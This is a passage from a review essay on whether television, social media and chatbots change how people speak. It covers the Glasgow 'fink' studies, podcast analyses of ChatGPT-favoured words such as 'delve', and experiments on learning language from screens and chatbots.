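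Stuart-Smith suggests that television strengthens forms that viewers already use. In Glasgow, people had come to associate "fink" with tough, streetwise young people, and a drama full of such characters might reinforce that association. This could explain why the teenagers used the new sounds more when reading the word list, which they treated as a performance, laughing and playing up to the fieldworker. Lawson (2014), in *'Don't even [θ/f/h]ink aboot it'*, also looks to social identity, whose role in the spread of "fink" he considers much less well understood than that of the media. Stuart-Smith's suggestion is plausible, but it was developed after the results were known and needs a separate test.

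The sceptics predicted that viewing would make no difference to pronunciation once researchers allowed for personal contacts. The first-year results are only modest evidence against that prediction, because the group was small, the measure of local contact was crude, and the results reversed in the second year.

### Could the sounds have arisen without London?

Trudgill objects that Glasgow may not have got these sounds from London. He points out that Australians have also begun to replace "l" with a vowel, and that nobody should assume either they or Glaswegians learned it from Londoners. He also thinks "fink" in Glasgow is one of the changes that varieties of English develop independently.

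In reply, Sayers says that the Glasgow team measured several possible influences rather than assuming a source. The team also accepts that the forms were in the city before *EastEnders* began in 1985. Observers had noted occasional examples since the 1950s, and Stuart-Smith suggests that men who had met Londoners during military service may have brought some of the forms home.

This reply weakens Trudgill's objection but does not refute it. Independent development could explain how "fink" arose in Glasgow, but not why the soap's fans used it more than their classmates did in the first year. Trudgill would need another explanation for that, such as that a particular kind of teenager became a fan. But if he is right about where the sounds came from, the similarity between London and Glasgow pronunciations is not by itself evidence of television's influence, and the case for that influence depends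 entirely on the comparison between viewers.

### Brazil, Uruguay, Denmark and Japan

Studies in Brazil found a link between television and grammar. In standard Portuguese "they speak" is "eles falam", but many Brazilians say "eles fala", without the plural ending on the verb. Anthony Naro found in 1981 that people who reported more exposure to the media used the standard forms more often. He and Marta Scherre found a similar link in 1996 with a measure that combined exposure and engagement. Telenovelas, Brazil's soap operas, are an obvious place to hear the standard endings.

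If viewers learned these endings from television, linguists were wrong to think that television passes on only words and catchphrases. But schools also teach the standard endings, and people who hope to rise socially may both follow dramas about wealthy families and be careful with their verb endings. The Brazilian studies support the Glasgow finding that involvement with programmes predicts speech, but they too have difficulty showing which came first.

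Ana Maria Carvalho studied Portuguese speakers in northern Uruguay, near the Brazilian border. Younger people there were adopting a Brazilian pronunciation in which "tia" (aunt) begins with a "ch" sound. Some said they wanted to talk like people on Brazilian television, and Carvalho titled her 2004 article "I speak like the guys on TV". Glasgow's teenagers had no such wish to sound like Londoners. But Stuart-Smith notes that Carvalho found no correlation between television and pronunciation. Brazilians also live just across an open border, so contact with them is a strong rival explanation, even if the speakers who named television as their model were sincere.

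Kristiansen and his colleagues tested Danish pupils' attitudes to speech but not the effects of television viewing. When asked directly which way of speaking they liked best, the pupils tended to favour their local one. But when they rated recorded voices without knowing that the test was about accents, they preferred Copenhagen speech and found the modern Copenhagen voices the most dynamic. Young Danes' speech has moved in the same direction as these hidden preferences, which supports Kristiansen's view that values matter.

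Television's role in Denmark remains an inference. Copenhagen is also the country's political, commercial and educational centre, so pupils have many reasons besides television to admire its speech. Teenagers in Glasgow disliked London accents, which seems to contradict Kristiansen, but the researchers asked them about those accents openly. A test that hid its purpose, as the Danish one did, might have given a different result.

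Japanese linguists have been readier than British or American ones to attribute changes in speech to television, on thinner evidence. Shoji Takano and Ichiro Ota studied intonation in two remote areas at opposite ends of Japan. Young people in both areas used the flatter pitch of young Tokyo speakers, although they seemed to have little opportunity to meet any. The distance makes television a plausible explanation, but the study did not record what they watched. Much of the research on "be like" has the same gap.

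Speakers can adopt an outside pattern without copying its sound, as a change in the southern Japanese city of Kagoshima shows. Words there have one of two melodies, with the high pitch on either the last syllable or the one before it. Haruo Kubozono found that young people had switched some words from one melody to the other. They had moved the high pitch of "Brazil" to the last syllable and that of "doughnut" to the one before it. Words that have a sharp fall in pitch in Tokyo now fall in Kagoshima too, but with Kagoshima's own melodies. Kubozono attributes the change to the media, but a new highway had ended the city's isolation in the 1980s, and the city was popular with tourists.

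### Social media

The Glasgow recordings are older than Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. In Stuart-Smith's 2007 analysis, young people who played computer games alone were slightly more likely to say "fink" on the word list, and those who used chatrooms were somewhat less likely to say it in conversation. These findings about solitary games and typed chat are of little use for predicting the effects of a medium in which teenagers listen to other teenagers for hours.

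In a 2025 talk, *Social media and Sociolinguistic Change*, Ilbury argues that linguists can no longer treat the media as irrelevant. He contrasts journalists' confident claims about TikTok accents with research evidence that is "less conclusive". His examples are African American English and Multicultural London English, a way of speaking that developed among young Londoners of many backgrounds. Online videos give them a wide audience and link them to particular kinds of people. Viewers elsewhere may then borrow from these varieties or judge their speakers differently.

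Ilbury proposes to study how people respond to such representations, not only whether a medium changed a sound. This would capture effects that an accent survey misses, such as when a teenager still talks like her parents but now thinks a London accent is cool. The proposal doesn't show that social media have changed anyone's pronunciation, so the claim that young Britons take their accents from TikTok still needs the kind of evidence the Glasgow team collected.

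Such evidence should be easier to collect now, because a phone can log every video a person watches, whereas the Glasgow researchers had to rely on teenagers' own accounts of what they watched. Sayers suspects that social media are much closer to conversation than television is, because users reply to each other. If so, a link between an accent and time spent online might come from friends talking to each other, and researchers would need to separate those messages from videos by strangers.

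### Which levels of language changed, and how fast

| Place | What changed | Over what period | Evidence on individual viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Regional vowels | Regions diverged for much of the twentieth century; retreat began among people born between about 1950 and the late 1960s | Not measured |
| Italy | Language spoken at home | From about half speaking dialect in 1974 to 14% in 2015 | No correlation in Saladino's study |
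| Glasgow | A few consonants | Rare in the 1950s, about a third of pronunciations by 2003 | Linked to engagement in the first year, contradicted in part in the second |
| Brazil | Verb endings | Comparison of speakers, not a measured change over time | Linked to exposure and engagement |
| Uruguay | One consonant change | Comparison of older and younger speakers | Speakers mention television, but no correlation |
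| Japan | Pitch of sentences and words | About one generation | Not measured |

There is some evidence that television has affected individual consonants but no good evidence that it has affected vowel systems, as Lesley Milroy's distinction between changes "off the shelf" and "under the counter" would predict. The Brazilian verb endings fit the distinction less well, since linguists usually consider grammar hard to borrow. But most Brazilians had already met the standard endings at school or in print, so television may have encouraged viewers to use forms they knew, much as it may have encouraged Glaswegians to say "fink".

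These changes also took decades. In Glasgow, the new consonants were rare for about thirty years and then spread quickly in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1997, the researchers heard no examples of "v" for "th" in conversation, and six years later they heard only a handful. ChatGPT has been available for four years, and people have talked with it aloud for less than that. If a survey today found no effect on pronunciation, it would be weak evidence against a later effect, because a survey of Glasgow in the 1950s would have found almost no examples of "fink". Vocabulary can change much faster, so researchers looking for chatbots' influence on speech have started there.

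## Recorded speech since ChatGPT: podcasts and academic talks

Researchers studying whether people have internalized AI vocabulary have turned to podcasts, because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentences into unscripted talk. Many podcasts are fairly free conversation, and old episodes show how people spoke before ChatGPT. Lectures and speeches are weaker evidence, because the speaker may be reading a text that ChatGPT wrote.

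The largest study is by Yakura and colleagues, who published an expanded version in July 2026. They found good evidence that words ChatGPT uses especially often became more common on science and technology podcasts, but much weaker evidence for podcasts in general. "Delve", the best known of these words, later fell below its expected level.

### How the podcast study works

The researchers kept 824,634 of 1.4 million English-language episodes from January 2017 to April 2026, or about 737,000 hours of audio that seemed spontaneous. They first required at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute slice from the middle of each episode. This removed monologues, but not pairs of hosts reading from a script. They therefore had three assistants listen to clips from 399 episodes and rate how spontaneous they sounded, judging by hesitations, repetitions, self-corrections and fillers such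 as "um". The researchers then trained a program on these ratings, and it classified about 90% of test episodes correctly.

They also transcribed every episode with the same software. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common from May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription program, and a similar change could have created a false rise in "delve". They used another program to exclude irrelevant uses of words, such as mentions of Taylor Swift from the count of "swift".

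Some scripted speech probably remains, because the program classified each episode by its middle, while the word counts seem to cover the whole episode. A host who talks freely for an hour may still open with an introduction drafted by ChatGPT that uses a phrase like "delve into".

To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT models to polish, improve or clarify texts that people had written. They then gave each word a score:

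GPT score = ln(odds that an edited text contains the word) − ln(odds that an original text contains it)

If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 10% of the edited versions, its odds rise from 1/99 to 1/9, or 11-fold, so its score is ln 11, or about 2.4. "Delve" scored above 4, so editing raised its odds more than 50-fold. The main scores come from scientific abstracts edited by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the models behind ChatGPT in its first 18 months.

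### A synthetic control for "delve"

The researchers used a synthetic control to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. Economists had used this method to estimate the effect of California's tobacco control programme by comparing the state with a weighted mix of other states. Yakura and colleagues compared "delve" with a weighted mix of other words, in five steps:

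1. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". If people said "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" would become rarer, and including it in the control would exaggerate the effect.
2. They kept only words that GPT models neither strongly favoured nor strongly avoided, since ChatGPT should have affected these least.
3. From these they chose the 100 words whose use had followed the path most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT.
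4. They weighted the words so that the mix matched the earlier path of "delve" as closely as possible. The result was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with six other words making up the rest.
5. They followed the same mix after ChatGPT's release and compared it with the actual use of "delve".

If the mix implied that 2% of episodes would contain "delve", and 2.88% did, the word would be 44% above its control.

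The words in the mix are related to "delve" only in that their use changed in a similar way for six years. The method assumes that this similarity would have continued without ChatGPT. That is reasonable for the following 18 months but less safe for the following three years, when new topics could have affected the use of "dose" or "Mars".

The researchers checked whether the gap could be due to chance by applying the same procedure to each of the 100 comparison words, which ChatGPT should hardly have affected. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" departed from its control more than any of them did, allowing for how well each had matched its control beforehand. The p-value is therefore 1 in 101, or about 0.01, the lowest this test can give. Four variations of the method gave p-values from 0.01 to 0.09, and 0.09 was the lowest possible in the variation that used only ten comparison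 words.

### Results by type of podcast

The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its control in two periods, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
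| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

Only science and technology podcasts show a clear rise in the use of "delve". Business is borderline, and the intervals for the other three categories include zero. The intervals also overlap, so the table is weak evidence that podcasters in one field took up the word more than those in another. The rise in science and technology was about as large after the researchers removed the ten shows that used "delve" most, so it did not depend on a few shows.

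The word remained rare. In a smaller collection of podcasts, described below, its use rose from about three to about four times per million words, which is roughly 110 hours of talk at 150 words a minute.

### The 36 most favoured words

A single word can become popular for many reasons, so the researchers also examined 3,535 others. They built a control for each word and measured how much the trend in its use changed relative to the control when ChatGPT came out. This analysis covers only science and technology podcasts.

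Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 became more common after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them by a statistically clear margin. They include "showcase", "boast", "meticulous" and "intricacies". The other eight became less common, two of them by a statistically clear margin, including "underscore", which GPT models strongly favour.

The average change in trend for the 36 words was 0.030 a year on a base-10 logarithmic scale. That would put a typical word about 11% above its control after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report a median peak of about 50%, which is much higher because it takes each word at its highest point. Words lower in the ranking changed less, with an average of 0.013 for the top tenth of words and 0.004 for all of them. This gradient is some of the study's best evidence, because a general change in how podcasters talk would probably not follow ChatGPT's preferences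 so closely.

The researchers needed the GPT score because many words become more or less common for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. When they ignored the score and looked for the clearest changes, the steepest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus". "Python" and "GPU" rose, probably because more people were discussing machine learning.

To test whether ChatGPT merely favoured words that were already spreading, the researchers repeated the analysis with other release dates. For 28 dates at least 18 months before the real release, the average change for the 36 words was almost exactly zero. In this simplified calculation, the change was 0.033 at the real date and peaked at 0.042 for September 2023. The p-value of 0.034 is again the lowest the test can give, but neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the 28 dates provide far fewer independent tests. The result makes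 an existing trend an unlikely explanation, though it cannot exclude another cause that began at about the same time.

The words that GPT models most avoid did not become rarer, so this finding gives no sign that the favoured words were replacing others. The researchers did not measure how varied people's speech was.

### Why did "delve" fall again?

The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then declined. One explanation is that people began to avoid it because it had become a well-known sign of ChatGPT, and a speaker who used it risked sounding lazy or inauthentic. The other explanation is that ChatGPT stopped using it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited scientific abstracts, it raised the odds of "delve" about 380-fold, compared with about 100-fold for GPT-4 Turbo and 40-fold for GPT-4o. GPT-5 used the word slightly less than the human authors had. *Beyond Via* (2026) also reports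 that newer models have abandoned "delve" and "intricate".

The podcast data cannot separate these explanations because, as Han points out, the models and public awareness changed at about the same time. GPT-4o became free to use in May 2024, just as the mockery was spreading. The two causes may also be connected. Yakura and colleagues think OpenAI reacted to the attention by changing how often its models used certain words. If so, mockery would have reduced the use of "delve" both directly and through the models.

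Comparing "delve" with other words doesn't settle the question either. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their controls. They seem to have attracted less ridicule, which fits the first explanation. But GPT models also kept favouring most such words after their preference for "delve" had begun to weaken, which fits the second.

The timing slightly favours the explanation that speakers were avoiding "delve". GPT-4o still used the word far more than people did when the decline began, so its users were probably still meeting it more often than they had before ChatGPT. Reduced exposure to the word might have brought speakers' use partway back to its old level, but should not have pushed it below that level until models used the word less than people did. However, these figures come from editing scientific abstracts, and nobody knows how often "delve" appeared in the replies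 that podcasters read.

It is also unclear how far "delve" fell below its expected level. The only interval entirely below zero is for the general sample, which had shown no clear rise. If that fall is real, people who had never taken up the word from ChatGPT also began to avoid it. But the control may have become unreliable more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and part of the apparent fall would then be an error.

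*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that the use of AI-favoured words also rose and fell in 2.5 million scientific papers as the models developed. Updates to the assistants could explain this even if authors' habits did not change.

For a better test, Han suggests comparing words that models favour equally but that differ in how widely people recognize them as typical of AI.

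### A smaller podcast study

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, examined 22.1 million words from 17 popular science and technology podcasts. They took the same number of episodes of each show from before and after 2022, excluding that year. They listened to a sample episode of each podcast to check that the show was unscripted.

Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 occurred. Together, these 20 became about 23% more common. A comparison group of 87 synonyms rose by only about 3%, which was not statistically significant.

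The results for individual words were mixed. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "crucial" fell by 25% and "realm" by 18%. "Align" rose by 37%, but the researchers suspect that some of the increase came from discussions of aligning AI with human values. "Delve" rose by 47%, from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words, but the increase was not statistically significant.

This result is consistent with the larger study, since the two estimates for "delve" in science and technology podcasts, 47% and 44%, are almost the same. It is less certain because Anderson and colleagues' rates amount to about 32 uses of the word before 2022 and 50 afterwards, too few to rule out chance. The close match is partly luck, because their later period runs from 2023 into 2025 and so includes some of the decline.

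The studies' results differ for "crucial", which rose relative to its control in the larger study but fell in Anderson and colleagues' comparison. They compared two periods without estimating how use would have changed anyway. If "crucial" was already declining and the decline then slowed, its use could fall between their two periods and still rise relative to a control. The choice of shows may also matter. *Lex Fridman* alone supplied nearly a third of the words in their later period, up from about a fifth in the earlier one, so one host and his guests could noticeably affect the results.

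Anderson and colleagues suggest that AI may have amplified changes already under way, since many of the words were becoming more common before ChatGPT. They had no way to estimate what would have happened without it. Yakura and colleagues' tests of earlier dates are evidence against a steady existing trend as the full explanation, but AI could still have sped up changes that had barely begun.

### Academic talks

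Academic talks are useful because researchers can compare them with the speakers' own writing. For *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. They tracked eight words typical of ChatGPT, including "significant", "crucial", "comprehensive" and "enhance".

At one leading conference, these words became more common in 2024 in both the abstracts and the talks for the same group of papers, but the rise was smaller in the talks. This would be expected if assistants put many of the words into the abstracts and the speakers picked up only some of them. However, people use "comprehensive" and "enhance" less in speech than in writing, and the researchers warn that this makes the abstracts and talks hard to compare.

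Even the smaller rise in the talks may not mean that speakers had internalized the words. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that speakers may have prepared their talks or slides with an AI assistant. The subject matter had also changed. "Capabilities" is one of the eight words, and by 2024 many machine learning researchers were working on the capabilities of language models.

Yakura and colleagues analysed a much larger collection, 360,445 talks on the YouTube channels of research institutions. "Delve" again departed from its control more than any comparison word did, and "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" also rose. Because most academic talks are prepared, the researchers did not screen these for spontaneity. The result confirms that academics said these words aloud more often, but not that they chose them without ChatGPT's help.

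| Study | Recordings | How free the speech was | Result for "delve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and colleagues, podcasts | 824,634 episodes | Screened by a trained program | 44% above its control in science and technology |
| Yakura and colleagues, talks | 360,445 talks | Mostly prepared | Clear rise relative to its control |
| Anderson and colleagues | 1,326 episodes | One sample episode checked per show | 47% rise, not significant |
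| Geng and colleagues | More than 1,000 talks | Mostly prepared | Not among the eight words |

### Speech in parliament

Parliamentary transcripts go back many years, but members often read from a text. According to PoliticsHome, British MPs and peers said "I rise to speak" 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 times in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. One Labour MP told the site that he and his team play "ChatGPT Bingo", listening for phrases that suggest a colleague's speech came from the chatbot.

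The comparison with 2024 exaggerates the rise, because Parliament closed for several weeks that year for a general election. The election also brought in hundreds of new members, who may have preferred a formal opening. The increase since 2023 is still large, and ChatGPT is a plausible cause, but if members are reading out text it generated, they have not internalized the phrase.

People have also ridiculed the phrase, as they did "delve". The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat complained about the phrase in the House of Commons.

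*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examines written statements to the British Parliament and written proposals by members of the Swedish parliament. The researchers deliberately avoided speeches because official transcripts leave out hesitations and correct grammar, and because language models are hard to prompt to imitate spontaneous speech, which would have made it difficult to train a detector. Their detector flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of the British statements from the first four months of 2026. It also flagged 2.4% of those from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a small part of the later figure is probably error. In Sweden the share rose from 1.0% in the 2021–22 session to 9.4% in 2025–26. None of the texts disclosed any use of AI.

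American political writing changed later. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) examines 146,239 press releases from members of Congress and finds that their use of the em dash, which is often associated with AI, stayed flat through 2024 and rose in 2025. Like the British and Swedish results, this is evidence about what politicians' offices publish. A better test of politicians' own speech would use unprepared exchanges, such as replies to interruptions in a debate, from the same members before and after ChatGPT.

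### Is the effect on a "population scale"?

Yakura and colleagues found a clear rise in "delve" in science and technology podcasts, which are also the source of their results for the 36 words. In the general sample, "delve" was 9% above its control, with an interval from −15% to +32%, so the study neither establishes nor rules out an effect on podcasters in general. This evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that people have internalized ChatGPT's vocabulary "at a population scale".

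The researchers suggest that the vocabulary reached the public by spreading from science and technology into education and business. The table can't show this spread, because it covers the same six months for every category. Podcasters in education and business may have picked up the words directly from ChatGPT.

Even a clear rise in the general sample would not show that the whole population had changed. Podcast hosts and guests choose to speak in public, and many talk for a living. They may use ChatGPT to research topics or prepare questions, then repeat its words in conversation without reading from a script. A nurse who uses it twice a month to write emails has much less exposure to its style and less reason to adopt it. Science and technology podcasters probably also took up AI assistants earlier than most people.

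The study tracked words rather than individual speakers, so "delve" could have become more common partly because the shows and guests changed. The researchers also didn't know which speakers used ChatGPT. Their experiment shows that people can pick up words directly from a chatbot, but the podcasters may have learned "delve" second-hand.

Podcasters are still worth studying as possible early adopters, like the few Philadelphians who first said "be like", and they reach far larger audiences. But many new expressions never spread beyond the people who first use them, and "delve" was already declining among podcasters within two years. To find out whether ordinary speakers have changed how they talk, researchers would need to record the same people's everyday conversations at intervals and track how much they use AI assistants.

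## Controlled experiments on picking up language from screens and from chatbots

Podcast recordings can't show where a particular speaker picked up "delve". In an experiment, researchers decide who sees or hears which words and in what form, so they can test whether people learn from a screen and whether they learn more when someone replies. Replies seem to help infants a great deal and adults much less.

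### Infants and toddlers

Young infants can hear differences between the sounds of all languages, but between 6 and 12 months they lose much of this ability for foreign sounds. *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether hearing Mandarin could reverse the loss in American nine-month-olds. Each infant attended twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, in which native Mandarin speakers read picture books aloud and played with toys. A control group had the same sessions in English.

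The researchers then played one Mandarin consonant repeatedly and sometimes switched to a similar one, a contrast that English does not have. An infant who turned its head at the switch saw a mechanical toy, such as a bear banging a drum. The infants who had heard about five hours of Mandarin were correct 65.7% of the time, about as often as infants raised in Taiwan. The control group was correct 56.7% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

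Other infants received the same material from the same speakers on DVD, with either picture and sound or sound alone. They did no better than the control group, although they heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables and the live group heard only about 33,000.

With the DVDs, no speaker was in the room to look at the infants, use their names and react to them, and we cannot tell from the experiment which of these mattered. In the University of Washington's announcement, Kuhl said that infants learn these sounds "only if the language is produced by a human", but humans also produced the language on the DVDs. Observers rated the infants as less attentive to the recordings, at 2.8 out of 5 for the video and 1.5 for the sound alone, compared with 3.5 for the live speakers. Attention is probably not the whole explanation, since the infants who saw the video paid more attention than those who only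 listened but learned no more. The groups were small, and only ten infants completed the live Mandarin sessions.

Case studies had already suggested that children learn a first language poorly from television. *Language learning with restricted input* (Sachs, Bard and Johnson, 1981) describes two hearing brothers whose deaf mother neither spoke nor signed to them. The older boy, aged three years and nine months, had heard speech on television and briefly at nursery school. His speech was behind his age and oddly structured. With help, he lost the odd patterns within about five months, and his later speech and school performance were normal. His younger brother, who at first didn't speak at all, then learned normally with the older boy as a model.

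*Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning*, a later paper, says that the parents tried and failed to teach English by television, which overstates the evidence. The older boy had learned some speech, either from television or at nursery school. He had also had almost no conversation, spoken or signed, so his difficulties do not show what television does for a child who has people to talk to.

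Video calls let researchers separate the effect of an adult's replies from the effect of her physical presence. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes an experiment in which an adult taught two-year-olds invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action. Some children met her in person, some talked with her on a video call, and some watched a recording of her call with another child. All the children then saw two clips side by side and heard "Where is meeping?" They learned the verbs in person and on the call, but not from the recording. Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds* attributes this to the adult's responsiveness.

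However, toddlers don't always learn a word from someone on a screen, even when she responds to them. *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) tested whether 176 toddlers would learn the invented word "modi" from a speaker who was either in the room or on a screen, and who either responded to the child or followed a script. She looked into a bucket and said "I see a modi!", so the child had to work out that she meant the hidden object and not the visible one. Children of about 24 months learned the word only when the speaker was in the room and responded to them. Those of about 30 months learned it from the speaker in the room even when she followed the script. Neither age group learned it from the speaker on the screen, whether or not she responded.

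The toddlers' inexperience with video calls, which were not yet common when Troseth and colleagues collected their data, may explain part of this result. In an earlier experiment they describe, two-year-olds talked and played "Simon Says" with a woman on a screen for five minutes. They then followed her directions to a hidden object about as well as children who were given directions in person. Toddlers may need to discover that a person on a screen can respond to them before they treat what she says as relevant.

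### Older children and adults

Children get better at learning from recordings at about age three. Gowenlock, Norbury and Rodd (2024), in *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development*, cite an experiment in which children aged 36 to 42 months learned verbs from video clips alone. Children aged 30 to 35 months learned the verbs only if an adult also interacted with them.

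Four-year-olds may learn little more from a story when the reader can respond to them. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* (Gaudreau, King and colleagues, 2020) compared 58 four-year-olds who heard an adult read a story in person, on a video call or in a recording that paused after each question. Children who watched the recording answered the questions less often, but the three groups did not differ on any of six tests of vocabulary and comprehension. All three did better than children who had never heard the story. Each group had only about 20 children, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

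Adults can even learn more from a recording than from a teacher in the room. Martin, Underwood and Molinaro (2019), in *I'm Doing Better on My Own*, taught Spanish students uncommon English words, such as "rake". The students remembered 32.8% of the words after watching a teacher on video, 21.1% after facing her in the room and 23.5% after hearing only her voice. A second experiment gave a similar result, including for invented words taught as Spanish. The researchers think the teacher's presence made the students perform worse, as an audience often does when a task is difficult. But she had to stay neutral and keep constant eye contact, so a friendlier lesson might have helped more.

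### Subtitled television

*Out-of-School Learning* (Baumeister, Hanushek and Woessmann, 2025) found much larger effects of television by comparing European countries that subtitle foreign programmes with countries that dub them. Viewers of a dubbed programme never hear the original English. The paper compared each country's English skills with its maths skills, because a country with good schools might do well in every subject.

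Subtitling raised English skills by more than one standard deviation, enough to move an average person above more than 84% of the comparison group. The effect was larger for listening and speaking than for reading, as we would expect if people learned from the soundtrack.

This was a comparison of countries rather than a controlled experiment. The result held after adjusting for each language's similarity to English, economic reasons to learn English, and cultural protectiveness. Countries that subtitle could still differ in some other way that affects English but not maths.

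Controlled experiments confirm that viewers can learn from the soundtrack, but the language of the subtitles matters. In *Watching Subtitled Films Can Help Learning Foreign Languages* (Birulés-Muntané and Soto-Faraco, 2016), Spanish students watched an hour-long television drama in English. Their listening skills improved more with English subtitles than with Spanish subtitles or none. In *Foreign Subtitles Help but Native-Language Subtitles Harm Foreign Speech Perception*, English subtitles helped Dutch viewers understand new sentences from a speaker they had already heard, while Dutch subtitles made those sentences harder to understand.

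These experiments don't necessarily contradict the comparison of countries, even though European broadcasters normally subtitle in the viewers' own language. The experiments compared different subtitles on the same English soundtrack, whereas dubbing removes the English altogether. Native-language subtitles may be a poor way to practise listening for an hour and still be far better than years of hearing no English on television.

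Subtitled television is good evidence that adults can learn from a medium that does not reply. It is weaker evidence that television changes how people speak their own language, which sceptics doubt. A Swede can learn English from films without giving up any Swedish, but a Glaswegian who starts to say "fink" for "think" has to replace an existing pronunciation.

### How researchers measure imitation

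Psychologists have studied how people's speech changes when they repeat recorded words. In the standard method, which Stephen Goldinger used in 1998, participants first read a list of words aloud, then repeat the same words after a recorded voice. Other listeners hear the recording and both of the participant's versions, and choose the version that sounds more like the recording. If participants don't imitate the voice, listeners should choose the later version half the time.

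Listeners hear recordings of a speaker from before and after exposure to another voice, and choose which sounds more like that voice. They usually choose the later recording somewhat more often than the 50 percent expected by chance, commonly in the high 50s or low 60s. In 2006, Jennifer Pardo found convergence of about this size between pairs who talked each other through a route on a map. The effect is real but slight, and many individual words show no audible imitation.

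Participants in the first kind of experiment imitate a recording, so pronunciation can change in the short term without anyone replying. But television viewers rarely repeat each word straight after hearing it, and Goldinger found much less imitation when people waited a few seconds before speaking. In a later experiment by Goldinger and Tamiko Azuma, though, people who had listened to recorded words still sounded slightly more like the recordings when they read the words aloud several days later.

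Imitation also depends on attitudes that people may not be aware of. Molly Babel asked New Zealanders to repeat words after an Australian, and their vowels became more like his. It made no difference whether he had flattered or insulted them, but those with a more favourable unconscious bias toward Australia imitated him more. This supports Kristiansen's view that subconscious values influence how people speak, at least over a few minutes.

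Few experiments have compared conversation and recordings directly. Stuart-Smith, Smith and colleagues did so in *Responding to accents after experiencing interactive or mediated speech* (2011), with 40 young Glaswegian men. Twenty played a word game with a woman from Sussex, and the others each watched a film of one of those games, so both groups heard the same kinds of words in her accent. Southern English speakers use different vowels in "cat" and "bath", while Scottish speakers generally use the same one. The men read a passage aloud before and after the game or film, and judged which of the two vowels a Londoner would use in various words.

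The researchers expected the game to have a stronger effect than the film. Neither group became better overall at predicting the Londoner's vowels. Both groups' own vowels shifted slightly, somewhat more after the film, though the difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance. The shift was general, with the tongue a little higher and further forward, and did not clearly reproduce the southern distinction.

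This is weak evidence that conversation has no advantage. The exposure lasted at most 20 minutes, and everyone had met the woman before the first test. The groups also differed before the game or film began, perhaps because the first men to volunteer played the game. The design is still useful because each viewer is paired with a player who hears nearly the same thing, but only the player can take part.

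### Matching the words of people and machines

People copy words more noticeably than sounds. If one person in a conversation calls a piece of furniture a "couch", the other often does too, even if she would normally say "sofa". Researchers measure this copying, called alignment, by having a partner use one of two names for an object and recording how often the participant uses the same name afterwards.

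In 2011, Holly Branigan and her colleagues tested whether people also pick up words from computers. Participants took turns naming pictures with a partner. The researchers told some of them that the partner was a person and others that it was a computer, but a script produced the answers in both cases. Participants repeated the partner's words more often when they believed it was a computer, and more often still when they thought the computer was basic.

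They probably did this to make themselves understood. A person who doubts that a machine will recognize "sofa" will stick to the word it has already used. Modern chatbots can handle almost any wording, so their users have less reason to copy their words. People who copy a word only to be understood by a machine also have no reason to keep using it when they talk to other people.

People seem to copy machine voices less than human ones. Michelle Cohn and her colleagues had participants repeat words after human voices and the voices of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The participants imitated both but shifted their speech further toward the human voices. In another experiment, which Stuart-Smith and colleagues cite, people adjusted their speaking rate to a virtual character's, and did so more if they considered themselves similar to the character.

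### The chatbot word-choice experiment

Yakura and colleagues tested whether people keep using a chatbot's words after the conversation ends. They registered their plan in advance, recruited 500 people online and excluded four for colour blindness. The remaining 496 played a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

The researchers prepared 18 pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", "fix" and "repair", and "glossy" and "shiny". Each participant met nine of the pairs. The researchers randomly assigned which set of words each participant's chatbot would use, so one person's chatbot always wrote "mug" and another's always wrote "cup". Because the assignment was random, the chatbot was not simply using words the participant already preferred.

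1. In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw six pictures and chose the one that the chatbot had described in writing. The participant then described the correct picture aloud. The chatbot used each of its nine words in four of the rounds.
2. The participant spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles.
3. With the chatbot gone, the participant described new pictures aloud for an imagined future player.
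4. The participant said whether anything about the chatbot's language had stood out, and then chose the better of two words for each of nine pictures.

| Stage | Used or chose a word when the chatbot had used it | Used or chose the same word when the chatbot had used its synonym |
|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| After the puzzles, with new pictures | 58% | 23% |
| Choice between two words | 63% | 37% |

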